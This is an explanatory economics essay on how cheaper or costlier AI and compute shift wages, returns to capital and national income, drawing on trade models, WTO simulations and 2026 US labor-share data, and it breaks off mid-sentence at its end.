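When AI costs $5.70, unskilled workers earn less than they did before AI, and a price rise to $5.72 would reduce their earnings by another 13 cents. But both harms occur together only while AI costs between about $5.69 and $5.71. Below that range, unskilled workers earn more than they did before AI.

The care industry also closes as soon as software firms adopt AI, which is typical when two industries switch which one is more skill-intensive. At the point of the switch, both need skilled and unskilled workers in the same ratio, and both can stay open with full employment only if the country's workforce happens to have that same ratio. So the benchmark shows that double harm is possible when all goods are traded, but gives little reason to expect it.

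### When care has to be local

If the country cannot import care, the price of care depends on domestic demand. Cheaper AI raises incomes and lets software firms export more. If those firms draw workers away from care, care becomes more expensive. A similar process, which economists call "Dutch disease", can follow the discovery of a valuable resource. The new industry attracts labor and capital, and local services become more expensive.

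Athey and Scott Morton point out that AI may push workers out of the expanding industry instead of pulling them in. Those workers then look for jobs in care and similar services, which lowers wages there and limits the rise in prices.

They also argue that expensive local services can make both groups of workers poorer. This is hard to reconcile with their benchmark, in which skilled and unskilled workers receive all domestic income. The extra money households pay for care goes to the people who provide it. If a country spends 10% of its income on AI and the price falls by 10%, real wages must rise by about 1% on average, so at least one group gains. Both groups could lose only if someone else, such as owners of scarce land, received part of the domestic income.

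### A supplier that sets its own price

Double harm occurs more easily in Athey and Scott Morton's main model. Both goods are now sold only at home, so domestic demand limits how far each industry can expand. Many software firms sell competing products, and each firm either adopts AI completely or keeps its old method. AI takes over all the unskilled work in software, and the displaced workers move to care. Software firms pay a foreign supplier for the AI.

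The model leaves out how a country without exports earns the money to pay that supplier. The table below therefore uses a modified version in which the supplier spends its fees on care. People spend 40% of their income on software, and about three-quarters of workers are unskilled. Without AI, a unit of software takes 15 minutes of skilled labor and 90 minutes of unskilled labor. The price of care stays fixed, and the last three rows are adjusted for the price of software and the variety of products.

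| | No AI | AI costs $10 per unit of software | AI costs $22 per unit of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled hourly wage | $20.00 | $13.60 | $14.68 |
| Skilled hourly wage | $40.00 | $58.83 | $54.51 |
| Cost of making a unit of software | $40.00 | $24.71 | $35.64 |
| Real unskilled wage | 100 | 82 | 77 |
| Real skilled wage | 100 | 178 | 143 |
| Real national income | 100 | 122 | 104 |

When AI can be imported for $10, displaced workers crowd into care work and their hourly wage falls by almost a third. Cheaper software offsets part of this loss, but they can still buy 18% less than before.

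When the supplier raises its price to $22, software firms sell less and lay off some skilled workers, who move to care. Working alongside them makes unskilled workers more productive, so the unskilled wage rises by about a dollar. But software has become so much more expensive that unskilled workers can buy less than they could when AI was cheap. Firms in this model rehire nobody until the old method becomes cheaper than AI, whereas in models where firms adjust their methods gradually, expensive AI would lead them to rehire some unskilled workers.

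The first firm to consider AI would pay up to $30 for it, because it would save an hour and a half of labor at $20 an hour. Once every firm has adopted it, the unskilled wage is only $14.68, so replacing the same labor is worth just over $22. Displacement therefore limits what the foreign supplier can charge. If the supplier charges that maximum, most of the benefit still leaves the country, whose real income is 4% higher than without AI instead of 22%.

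Displaced workers are harmed twice only if they first lose more in wages than they gain from cheaper software, and then, when AI's price later rises, lose more from the higher cost of living than they regain in wages. The result depends heavily on how the care sector combines skilled and unskilled labor. If the two are perfect substitutes there, a higher AI price changes neither group's wage in dollars, and both groups lose because they pay more for software. With 40% of spending on software, a 10% rise in its cost would lower real wages by about 4%. If care needs the two in fixed proportions, the return of skilled workers can raise the unskilled wage enough to prevent a second loss.

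The effect on wages also depends on how much skilled labor software needs. Suppose a unit of software takes half an hour of skilled labor and one hour of unskilled labor, and people spend half their income on software. AI at $5 lowers the real unskilled wage to 72% of its original level, while AI at its maximum price of about $15 lowers it to 73%. The wage is slightly higher at the maximum price because more expensive AI frees more skilled workers from software in this case, and they help the unskilled workers in care.

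The supplier can also charge each software firm a fixed fee for access, which reduces the number of firms and the variety of software. A firm that has to pay for access will pay less for each use, so raising one fee lowers the most the supplier can charge for the other. In the last column of the table, an access fee equal to half of what a firm already pays for its domestic license would lower the highest possible usage fee from $22 to about $18.60, if wages did not change. If a government caps only one fee, the supplier may therefore raise the other.

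Athey and Scott Morton recommend either regulating both fees or encouraging competition, and helping displaced workers become productive in fields such as nursing and teaching. Competition may not need much encouragement, because, as they note, open models and new entrants could keep prices down. The WTO gives DeepSeek as an example of a newcomer that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. But a country that lets its own skills and firms disappear after adopting foreign AI may later have less power to bargain over the price.

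### When AI lowers the price of a country's exports

AI can also hurt workers through their country's exports. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that labor-saving technology can lower the world price of labor-intensive exports, which would reduce the incomes of countries with abundant labor. A country with many call centers, for example, could lose business to AI even if it buys no AI itself.

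Suppose the country exports a labor-intensive service with the same cost shares as care in the original running example, 80% labor and 20% capital, and the service's world price falls by 10%. If the country keeps producing both goods, the wage falls by 14% and the rental rate on capital rises by 6%. Suppose also that the service makes up 60% of the country's output but only 30% of what its people buy. The lower price reduces their cost of living by 3%, so the real wage falls by about 11% and real national income by about 3%.

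In this case the country as a whole loses, not just its workers. The winners could not fully compensate the losers, whereas they could when the price of imported AI fell.

### Converging wages and diverging incomes

In a 2026 Heckscher-Ohlin model, a rich North has many skilled workers and a poor South has many unskilled ones. Trade gives each kind of worker the same pay everywhere, so the North is richer only because more of its workers are skilled. AI in the model can do skilled work as well as people can, but it can't do any unskilled work.

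As AI becomes abundant, skilled pay falls and unskilled pay rises, because the world has more skilled work to combine with each unskilled worker's labor. Average wages in the two regions converge. But most of the income from AI goes to the North, which owns 80% of the AI in the model's main case.

The table illustrates this with round numbers. The North has 20 people, half of them skilled, and the South has 80 people, a tenth of them skilled. Half of world income goes to skilled work and half to unskilled work. AI then adds the work of 64 people and costs nothing to run. The last column shows the opposite case, in which AI does only unskilled work.

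| Annual amount per person | No AI | AI does skilled work | AI does unskilled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage | $32,000 | $15,000 | $42,700 |
| Unskilled wage | $7,000 | $15,000 | $5,300 |
| Average wage in the North | $19,500 | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| Average wage in the South | $9,500 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Average income in the North | $19,500 | $53,400 | $37,500 |
| Average income in the South | $9,500 | $17,400 | $9,900 |

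When AI does skilled work, the average wage becomes the same in both regions, but Northern income rises from two to three times Southern income. The South is still better off than before.

In this example, the South would have to own about 44% of AI to keep the income gap from widening, and that share rises toward 66% as AI income grows relative to wages. The 2026 model also gives a share of around two-thirds. The required share is so high because most people live in the South, so its AI income is divided among many more people. The study that presents the model estimates that the South currently owns only a low single-digit percentage of AI capital. According to the study, hosting foreign data centers would not change this much, since the host country earns money from leases and electricity while most of the profit on chips and models goes to foreign owners.

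The paper also lists reasons for caution. Differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries. AI might make skilled workers more valuable instead of replacing them, in which case wages would diverge too. The model has no growth or investment, so it cannot show how AI affects countries that are trying to move into more advanced industries. It also assumes that AI owners keep earning large rents. If competition drove the price of AI down to its running cost, the gains would go to its users.

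Alonso and coauthors (2022) model robots that replace unskilled workers and find a less favorable result for wages. In the last column of the table, the South's average wage falls because most of its workers compete with the machines, while the North's rises because half of its workers benefit from them. Wages and capital income therefore both widen the gap between the two regions. Which model fits better depends on whether AI spreads faster in offices than robots do in factories and on farms.

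### Estimates from larger trade models

The WTO simulates many countries and industries, with AI services as a separate industry that sells to other firms. In the simulations, AI lowers trade costs and takes over about 3% of the tasks done by low-skilled workers and 7% to 9% of those done by medium- and high-skilled workers. The WTO compares the results for 2040 with a world without these effects. In the "no catch-up" scenario, poorer countries do not close the gap in digital technology. In the "catch-up" scenario, they improve their infrastructure and use AI more productively.

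| | GDP, no catch-up | GDP, catch-up | Rental rate relative to wages, no catch-up | Rental rate relative to wages, catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | +12.0% | +13.2% | +13.5% | +14.1% |
| AI exporters | +13.8% | +13.6% | +16.2% | +15.5% |
| AI importers | +10.7% | +13.0% | +12.1% | +13.2% |
| Low-income countries | +7.6% | +15.3% | +9.5% | +12.3% |
| High-income countries | +13.7% | +12.4% | +16.0% | +15.6% |

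Returns to capital rise relative to wages in every group of countries, including those that import AI. AI services use a lot of capital and replace labor, so they increase the demand for capital. The effect is larger in exporting countries because they produce the services. Catching up helps importing countries as a whole, but it also widens the gap between their returns to capital and wages.

Real wages still rise for workers at every skill level. By the earlier formula, if capital earns 40% of income, a 14-point gap between the rental rate and the wage takes only about 5.6 points from real wage growth. High-skilled workers' pay falls by 3% to 4% relative to that of low-skilled workers, because AI takes over more of their tasks. High-skilled workers' relative pay also falls in the North-South model, but by far more.

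These results assume that AI services reach about 2% of world output by 2040. If AI services grew beyond that share, the WTO expects the real wages and employment of medium- and high-skilled workers to fall. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) report in *Through the looking glass*, the staff paper behind the simulations, that the effects on income distribution depend on AI's long-run growth and on how well different factors of production complement one another. Because the model fixes the savings rate, it may understate how far new investment would hold down the rental rate.

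A country seems to need its own AI industry much less than it needs to use AI well. In a WTO simulation where lagging countries become better at producing AI services, importers' GDP rises by 11.5%, the same as when they only improve their digital infrastructure. Importers can buy the AI they need, and the AI industry is a small part of the economy.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about adoption in *AI Meets Trade*. They combine evidence on how much AI speeds up particular tasks with estimates of how quickly firms in each country will adopt it. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country, which raises income by about 1% to 10% after ten years. The United States is near the top of that range, along with countries such as Switzerland and Britain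 that specialize in finance and other knowledge-intensive services.

In some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries, cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain from AI. But a country that does not adopt AI while others do benefits only modestly. Its imports become cheaper, but so do the foreign products that compete with its exports. The loss from this competition is greatest for countries that sell knowledge-intensive services. Learning from trading partners could help late adopters, and under strong assumptions it triples the productivity gain in some Latin American countries.

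These estimates are of average income, so they do not show how workers fare compared with owners of capital. Filippucci and colleagues also leave out the cost of producing AI and the market power of its sellers. They consider this reasonable for the next ten years as long as competition passes the savings on to users. If a supplier could charge the highest price that firms will accept, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, importing countries would gain less than these estimates suggest.

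## What do the data show about wages and returns to capital during the AI boom?

The United States owns much of the world's compute and publishes detailed figures on pay, prices and profits, so it is a good place to look for the effects described so far. In 2026, the share of American business income that goes to workers fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947. But this is weak evidence of magnification, because many other changes would also lower workers' share.

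### What would count as evidence

When the world price of software rose in the running example, the wage bought less of both goods and a machine's rental bought more of both. Evidence of magnification in favor of compute would therefore include falling real wages and a rising real return on each machine. Compute-intensive goods should also become more expensive relative to other goods. If technology is also improving, those goods may become cheaper, but productivity in making them has to grow faster than their price falls.

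A falling labor share, by contrast, can accompany very different changes in wages and rental rates. The table shows four earlier cases and a new one in which firms with few rivals raise their profit margins from zero to 3% of income. In the first two rows, people spend 30% of their income on software.

| Change | Real wage | Real rental rate | Total real income of capital owners | Labor share (60% before) |
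|---|---|---|---|---|
| World price of software rises 10%, fixed compute | −7% | +13% | +13% | 55% |
| The same price rise, after companies build more compute and the country imports its care | +29% | −3% | +240% | 36% |
| 10% more compute, elasticity of 2 | +2% | −3% | +7% | 59% |
| Software firms need 10% less labor per unit, elasticities of 1 | −0.2% | +3% | +3% | 59% |
| Profit margins rise to 3% of income | −3% | −3% | +4.5% | 58% |

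Labor's share of income falls most in the case where workers gain most. Wider profit margins reduce both the wage and the rental rate of capital, so high corporate profits are not evidence that the rental rate has risen.

### The record low of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

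For the third quarter, Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gave a preliminary labor share of 53.0% and also called it the lowest on record. The Bureau must therefore have raised its second-quarter estimate above 53.0%. The first-quarter figure also changed, from 54.1% as reported by Indeed Hiring Lab to 53.7% as reported by Popular Information a few months later. Revisions of this size matter for claims about a single quarter, but not for a fall of 11 points over 25 years.

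| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 52.8% | 53.0% (preliminary) |
| Output per hour, change over a year | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Real hourly compensation, change over a year | −0.1% | +1.0% (preliminary) |
| Corporate profits, change over a year | +17.8% per unit of output | +23% in total |

The second-quarter profit figure covers only nonfinancial corporations. The third-quarter figure comes from EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), which compares it with 6% GDP growth before adjusting for inflation.

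Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported in December that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. The revised figures imply that real hourly compensation (pay and benefits adjusted for consumer prices) rose by about 0.7% over the year. The labor share was probably slightly below 53.0%, because the revision raised output but barely changed pay.

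Real pay has therefore been close to flat. In the second quarter it was about 1% above its 2024 average, while output per hour was 4% higher. Workers have not received the full productivity gain that they eventually get in Caselli and Manning's model, but they have not clearly lost either. The theorem also requires pay to fall in terms of every good, and an hour's wage buys far more AI than it did two years ago, so American workers have not experienced magnification in this strict sense.

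Prices explain much of the latest fall in the labor share. In the year to the second quarter, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 3.5% and output per hour rose 2.1%. The labor cost of a unit of output therefore rose 1.4%, while the price businesses received for it rose 4.7%. As a result, labor's share fell by nearly two percentage points, or about 3% of its earlier level.

In the second quarter alone, those prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4%, while unit labor costs rose at 1.2%. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, writes that oil drove inflation that spring and summer. Some of the income that moved away from labor in those months probably went to oil producers, who would have gained even without AI.

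### How to measure labor's share

Another measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6% in the third quarter and that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which it averages less than half. The share was 58% in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*.

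The two measures differ partly in how they treat self-employed people, whose income combines pay for their work with a return on their capital. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector and counts that amount as labor income. The national income measure counts only employees' pay as labor income. It also covers government and nonprofit organizations, which the Bureau leaves out.

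The treatment of taxes also affects the measured labor share. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, objects that the Bureau's total includes taxes on production and imports, which neither workers nor capital owners receive. Suppose a business produces output worth $100, of which $54 goes to workers, $38 to capital owners and $8 to the government in these taxes. Labor's share is 54% by the Bureau's method and 58.7% without the taxes. If a new tariff adds $1 to both the price and the tax, the Bureau's figure falls to 53.5%, while the figure without taxes stays the same.

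The correction matters because American customs duties have recently surged. In Prakken's adjusted series, labor's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but it did not fall further between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

His series ends just before the largest quarterly drop. Taxes are unlikely to account for all of that drop, because profits, which exclude these taxes, also rose sharply. In the year to the second quarter, nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 17.8%, while their labor costs per unit rose only 0.4%. The adjusted share may therefore fall once the series covers that quarter.

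A falling labor share is a less reliable sign that AI agents are spreading than Prakken suggests. Prakken calls it the "surefire marker" because agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations and so push the elasticity of substitution above 1. But higher oil prices or wider margins would also lower the labor share, and if AI and workers turn out to be complements, AI could spread widely while the labor share rises.

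### AI and older causes

Most of the decline happened before AI could have had much effect. The Bureau's indexes of labor costs and prices imply a labor share of about 54.5% in 2024, so roughly nine of the 11 points of decline had occurred by then. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the low labor share also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, investment, and reduced hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic.

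The growth figures give Daco some support. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. It grew at a 4.9% rate in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) is more open to an AI explanation and considers the combination of rising output and nearly flat hours a possible early sign that AI is making workers more productive. Its own analysis of the first quarter gives a reason for doubt, however, because growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labor and capital do not explain, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Spending on equipment and software, including AI, contributed more to growth in output per hour than efficiency did.

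That pattern resembles the earlier case in which compute grows, technology stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution is high. In that case, wages rise a little and labor's share falls. Growing market power would also lower labor's share, but it would reduce real wages. Real pay has changed too little to show which explanation is right.

The other suggested causes are older. Axios mentions factory robots, weaker private-sector unions and foreign outsourcing, and Popular Information adds the growth of gig work. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) adds concentrated industries, stronger patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes. Lower taxes can directly raise only after-tax profits, which rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Lower taxes do not explain why labor receives a smaller share of companies' pre-tax income.

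Axios also presents a more favorable view, that the investment that reduced labor's share may have raised workers' incomes by making the economy larger. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, rose 39% between 1984 and 2024. But household income is an imperfect measure of wages because it also depends on how many people in a household work and how many hours they work.

### Robots and regional AI

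National totals cannot show what would have happened without AI. Researchers therefore compare places, occupations or firms that a technology affected to different degrees.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. Using European data reduced the risk of attributing an American industry's other troubles to robots.

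One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's wages by about 0.8% and its employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with less exposed areas. But robots in Detroit also make cars cheaper for people elsewhere, a benefit that a comparison between areas leaves out. Allowing for trade between areas reduced the estimated national declines to 0.42% for wages and 0.2 percentage points for the employment rate. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over this period, so the total effect on average wages was small.

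These results fit the earlier case of automation that displaces workers without saving much money. They also fit the first years in Berg and colleagues' model, before investment raises wages again. The study did not measure the return on robots, so it does not show whether their owners gained what workers lost.

*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses patents to measure AI innovation in 238 regions from 2000 to 2017. It finds that a doubling of AI innovation reduced labor's share of regional income by 0.5% to 1.6%, which would lower the average share from 52% to between 51.2% and 51.7%. Highly skilled and medium-skilled workers lost mainly through lower wages. Low-skilled workers' wages fell too, but higher employment offset part of their loss.

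Patents show where people invent AI, which is not necessarily where companies use it. A region with many patents may earn more from licensing them. That income goes to the patent owners and lowers labor's share even if no worker in the region loses anything. The data also end five years before ChatGPT was released.

### Pay and hiring in exposed occupations

Newer studies of generative AI find more change in hiring than in pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little. The losses were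 concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which covers 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised jobs for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell compared with other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Junior employment fell mostly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

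The results match one part of the model by Asriyan and colleagues, in which AI takes over the first job of a career. But that model predicts lower pay for juniors and higher pay for seniors, and so far employment has adjusted instead of pay. Employers may find it easier to leave a position unfilled than to offer new graduates less than they offered last year's. Other explanations are possible, because many of the exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Comparing workers within the same firm removes part of this problem, but it doesn't account for a fall in demand for programmers across all firms.

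*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, ruling out average effects of more than 1% by 2024. The study combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their earnings and hours. It compared workers before and after they adopted chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but only 3% to 7% of the resulting productivity gain reached them as higher pay, a raise of roughly 0.2% at most.

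In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI developer Anthropic, measured exposure to AI partly by what people actually use it for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022, but they did find tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations.

All these studies estimate relative effects, so they don't show how AI changed the average wage. In the earlier three-factor example, exposed workers' pay fell by 12% and other workers' pay rose by 8%. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 20 points. It would find the same gap if exposed workers' pay fell by 20% and other workers' pay stayed the same, or if exposed workers' pay stayed the same and other workers' pay rose by 20%. The studies therefore provide some evidence that AI helps some workers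 relative to others, but almost none about how it divides income between workers and owners of compute.

### Who has earned the returns so far?

Chip makers sell to cloud firms, which rent computing power to AI developers, which sell AI to users. Accounts from early in the boom show large profits at the start of this chain and losses further along it. Nvidia earned $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, after spending about $13 billion on research. Amazon's cloud division had an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, much of it from ordinary cloud services. CNBC reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion.

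The rise in profits extends well beyond the AI industry. Baker compares profits in 2019 with those in the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, GDP grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, including drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 111% |
| Food processing | 48% |

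The figures for computers and information are what one would expect if AI raised its suppliers' income. But oil and drug companies own relatively little compute, so the return on compute can't explain why their profits grew as much or more. Daco expects technological change to favor large firms at first. He notes that in the 1990s a few companies captured the early gains from computing before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages then rose.

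American data also omit part of the income from AI hardware. According to Roytburg, net imports of the large computers used as AI servers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The wages and profits earned abroad from making this equipment don't appear in American figures for labor or capital income.

### Ordinary returns, market power and scarcity

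Profits in the chain combine several kinds of income that the theorem treats differently. The machine in the running example sells for $70,000 and has to earn about $2 an hour to cover 5% interest and 20% depreciation a year. If it costs only $30,000 to produce, the other $40,000 is the chip company's margin. Sold at its production cost, the machine would have to earn only 86 cents an hour. The other $1.14 pays for the margin, which covers research but may also include economic rent from market power.

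If a shortage raises the rental rate to $2.50, the owner of an existing machine earns another 50 cents an hour in scarcity rent. A company that buys a machine afterwards may get none of it. If buyers expect the higher rate to last, the chip company can raise its price to about $87,600, and $2.50 an hour again just covers interest and depreciation. The scarcity rent then goes to the chip company and to those who bought their machines early. Cloud firms could earn ordinary returns during a boom, even as rental rates rise.

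These kinds of income also differ in how long they should last. New supply removes scarcity rent, and competition reduces the chip company's margin, but the ordinary return lasts as long as companies use machines. Chip makers' large profits are therefore poor evidence of what owners of compute will earn in the long run.

Rental prices are the closest measure of the return on a unit of compute. The 2026 increases described above for H100 and Blackwell chips were much larger than consumer price inflation, which was below 4% a year, so many machines earned more in real terms. This is the best-supported sign of magnification, although a temporary shortage would raise rental prices in the same way.

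The price of AI services moved in the opposite direction. Prakken notes that the price per token, the unit in which developers charge for text from language models, is falling rapidly. If technology did not change, cheaper AI services would reduce the rental rate of compute. Suppose instead that the rental rate rises 20%, the price of an AI service falls 30% and wages do not change. If compute is 70% of the service's cost, companies can break even only if they produce 63% more from the same inputs. Expensive chips and cheap AI together therefore suggest rapid technical progress and demand that grows quickly as prices fall, as in the earlier case of elastic demand.

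Compute may also be too small a share of most industries' costs for these changes to affect national wages yet. In the running example, compute makes up 20% of the cost of care. If the rental rate rises by 20% and the price of care stays the same, the wage has to fall by 5%. If compute were only 1% of the cost, the wage would have to fall by 0.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly revises its data by more than that, so the fall would not be detectable.

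## How do gains to capital reach people who live mainly on wages?

The Stolper-Samuelson theorem is about wages and rental rates, and many people receive both. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in a cloud company earns a wage and also owns a little compute. Whether a change that favors compute helps the nurse depends on how much of their income comes from capital.

When the world price of software rose by 10% in the running example, the wage fell by 4% and the rental rate rose by 16%. For a household that spends 30% of its income on software, the cost of living also rose by 3%. The household's real income therefore changes by about

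20% × (share of its income from capital) − 7%.

| Share of income from capital | Income in dollars | Real income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4% | −7% |
| 10% | −2% | −5% |
| 35% | +3% | 0% |
| 40% (national average) | +4% | +1% |
| 80% | +12% | +9% |

The household breaks even if 35% of its income comes from capital. If it earns $65,000 in wages, it needs another $35,000 from capital, which requires $700,000 of assets returning 5% a year. The assets also have to be the right kind, since a family's home does not earn the rental rate on compute.

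### Who owns the capital?

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026) estimate that the bottom half of American households by wealth held 1.1% of all company shares and mutual funds owned by households in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate includes shares in both publicly traded and privately held corporations. For every additional $100 that households earn from these assets, the bottom half receives about $1.

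The top 1% held $28.3 trillion in shares in the third quarter of 2025, by the Federal Reserve's count, 19% more than a year earlier. The top 0.1% held nearly half of that. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, reports that in 2023 the top 1% owned 54% of shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%.

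Pension wealth is spread more widely than company shares. The Federal Reserve estimates that households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth hold 10.6% of defined-contribution pensions and 5.0% of defined-benefit pensions. They own more than a quarter of company shares, assuming the top 1% still own about 54%. But only defined-contribution pensions pass a higher return on to workers, because they pay out whatever their investments earn. A defined-benefit pension promises a fixed income, so a higher return mainly helps the employer who has to fund it.

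Rising stock prices have made wealth more unequal. The top 1% owned 31.7% of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom. The gains in stock prices partly reflect forecasts of future profits, so they could disappear if AI earns less than investors expect.

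Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation. Index funds also miss some of the gains because they hold only publicly traded companies. Private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

High earners own most of the capital, but AI may also threaten their jobs more than other people's. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares the two effects in Britain using a survey of 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The top tenth of earners also had the most wealth, kept more of it in risky assets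 such as shares, and relied least on wages.

The paper studies AI using the model by Moll and colleagues, in which automation permanently raises the return on wealth. Displacement lowers pay in exposed occupations, while higher productivity raises pay in every occupation. In the basic version, AI raises capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014.

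The results use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 100 if one person has everything.

| | Past automation | AI | AI that also assists exposed workers | AI, with firms choosing how much to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.1 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.9 | +7.2 | +7.2 | +13.7 |
| Capital's share of income (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
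| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In the basic AI case, the highest earners' wages fall, but their capital income rises by more. Replacing expensive workers saves firms the most money, so firms adopt more AI in the last column, and inequality changes most there. The average wage barely moves in any column, which means almost all the additional output goes to capital.

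The increase in wealth inequality is a more robust result than the narrowing of wage gaps, which nearly disappears if AI makes high earners more productive at the tasks they keep. The survey suggests that their jobs are well suited to this. Rockall and colleagues also assume that nobody can change occupation and that AI creates no new kinds of work. In the basic version, they don't forecast the size of the shift toward capital but assume it based on past automation.

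### Can the winners compensate the losers?

Whenever a change raises total income, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In the earlier example of a country with an income of 100, workers needed 4.2 to make up for their loss after software became more expensive, and owners of compute could give up 5.2 without being worse off than before.

The owners gain only 1 more than the workers lose, so it doesn't take much for the argument to fail. The owners cannot fully compensate the workers if transferring each dollar costs more than 24 cents in lost output, or if foreigners whom the government cannot tax own more than about a fifth of the compute. Foreign ownership is a real obstacle with AI, because a few rich countries own most of the compute.

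Some changes produce no surplus. In the earlier example with three factors of production, the amount of compute needed to replace exposed workers fell, and those workers lost 8% of their pay. Their loss was 1.6 out of a national income of 100, while the other workers and the owners of compute each gained 0.8 as a group. Compensating the exposed workers in full would use up both gains and leave everyone where they started.

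Even where there is a surplus, markets do not make the winners compensate the losers. Compensation takes a political decision, and the government has to identify who lost. In a conversation recorded in June 2026 with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel asked whether voters would support paying $200,000 a year to a laid-off Meta employee when many people with jobs earn much less. A payment to everyone avoids having to decide who lost a job to AI, but each person gets less from the same budget.

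Trammell thought that technology able to displace so many people would probably also enlarge the economy, unless it was only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. Imas was more worried about gradual job losses, because a sudden rise in unemployment can bring a quick government response, as it did in the pandemic. American telephone operators, for example, lost their jobs to automation over about 20 years and mostly moved into worse-paid work.

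### Transfers among workers

Caselli and Manning argue that if new technology raises the average wage, taxing the workers who gain is enough to compensate those who lose, without any tax on robots. When software became cheaper in the three-factor example, exposed workers lost 2.4 and other workers gained 3.2, both in dollars. A tax of three-quarters of that gain would cover the loss.

In Caselli and Manning's model, this tax does not affect production, because everyone works the same amount at any wage. But in practice, people may work less if the government takes most of a raise. Such transfers are also harder to arrange if the winners and losers live in different countries, and they redistribute only income that has already reached workers.

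Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a tax on wages can raise as labor's share of income falls:

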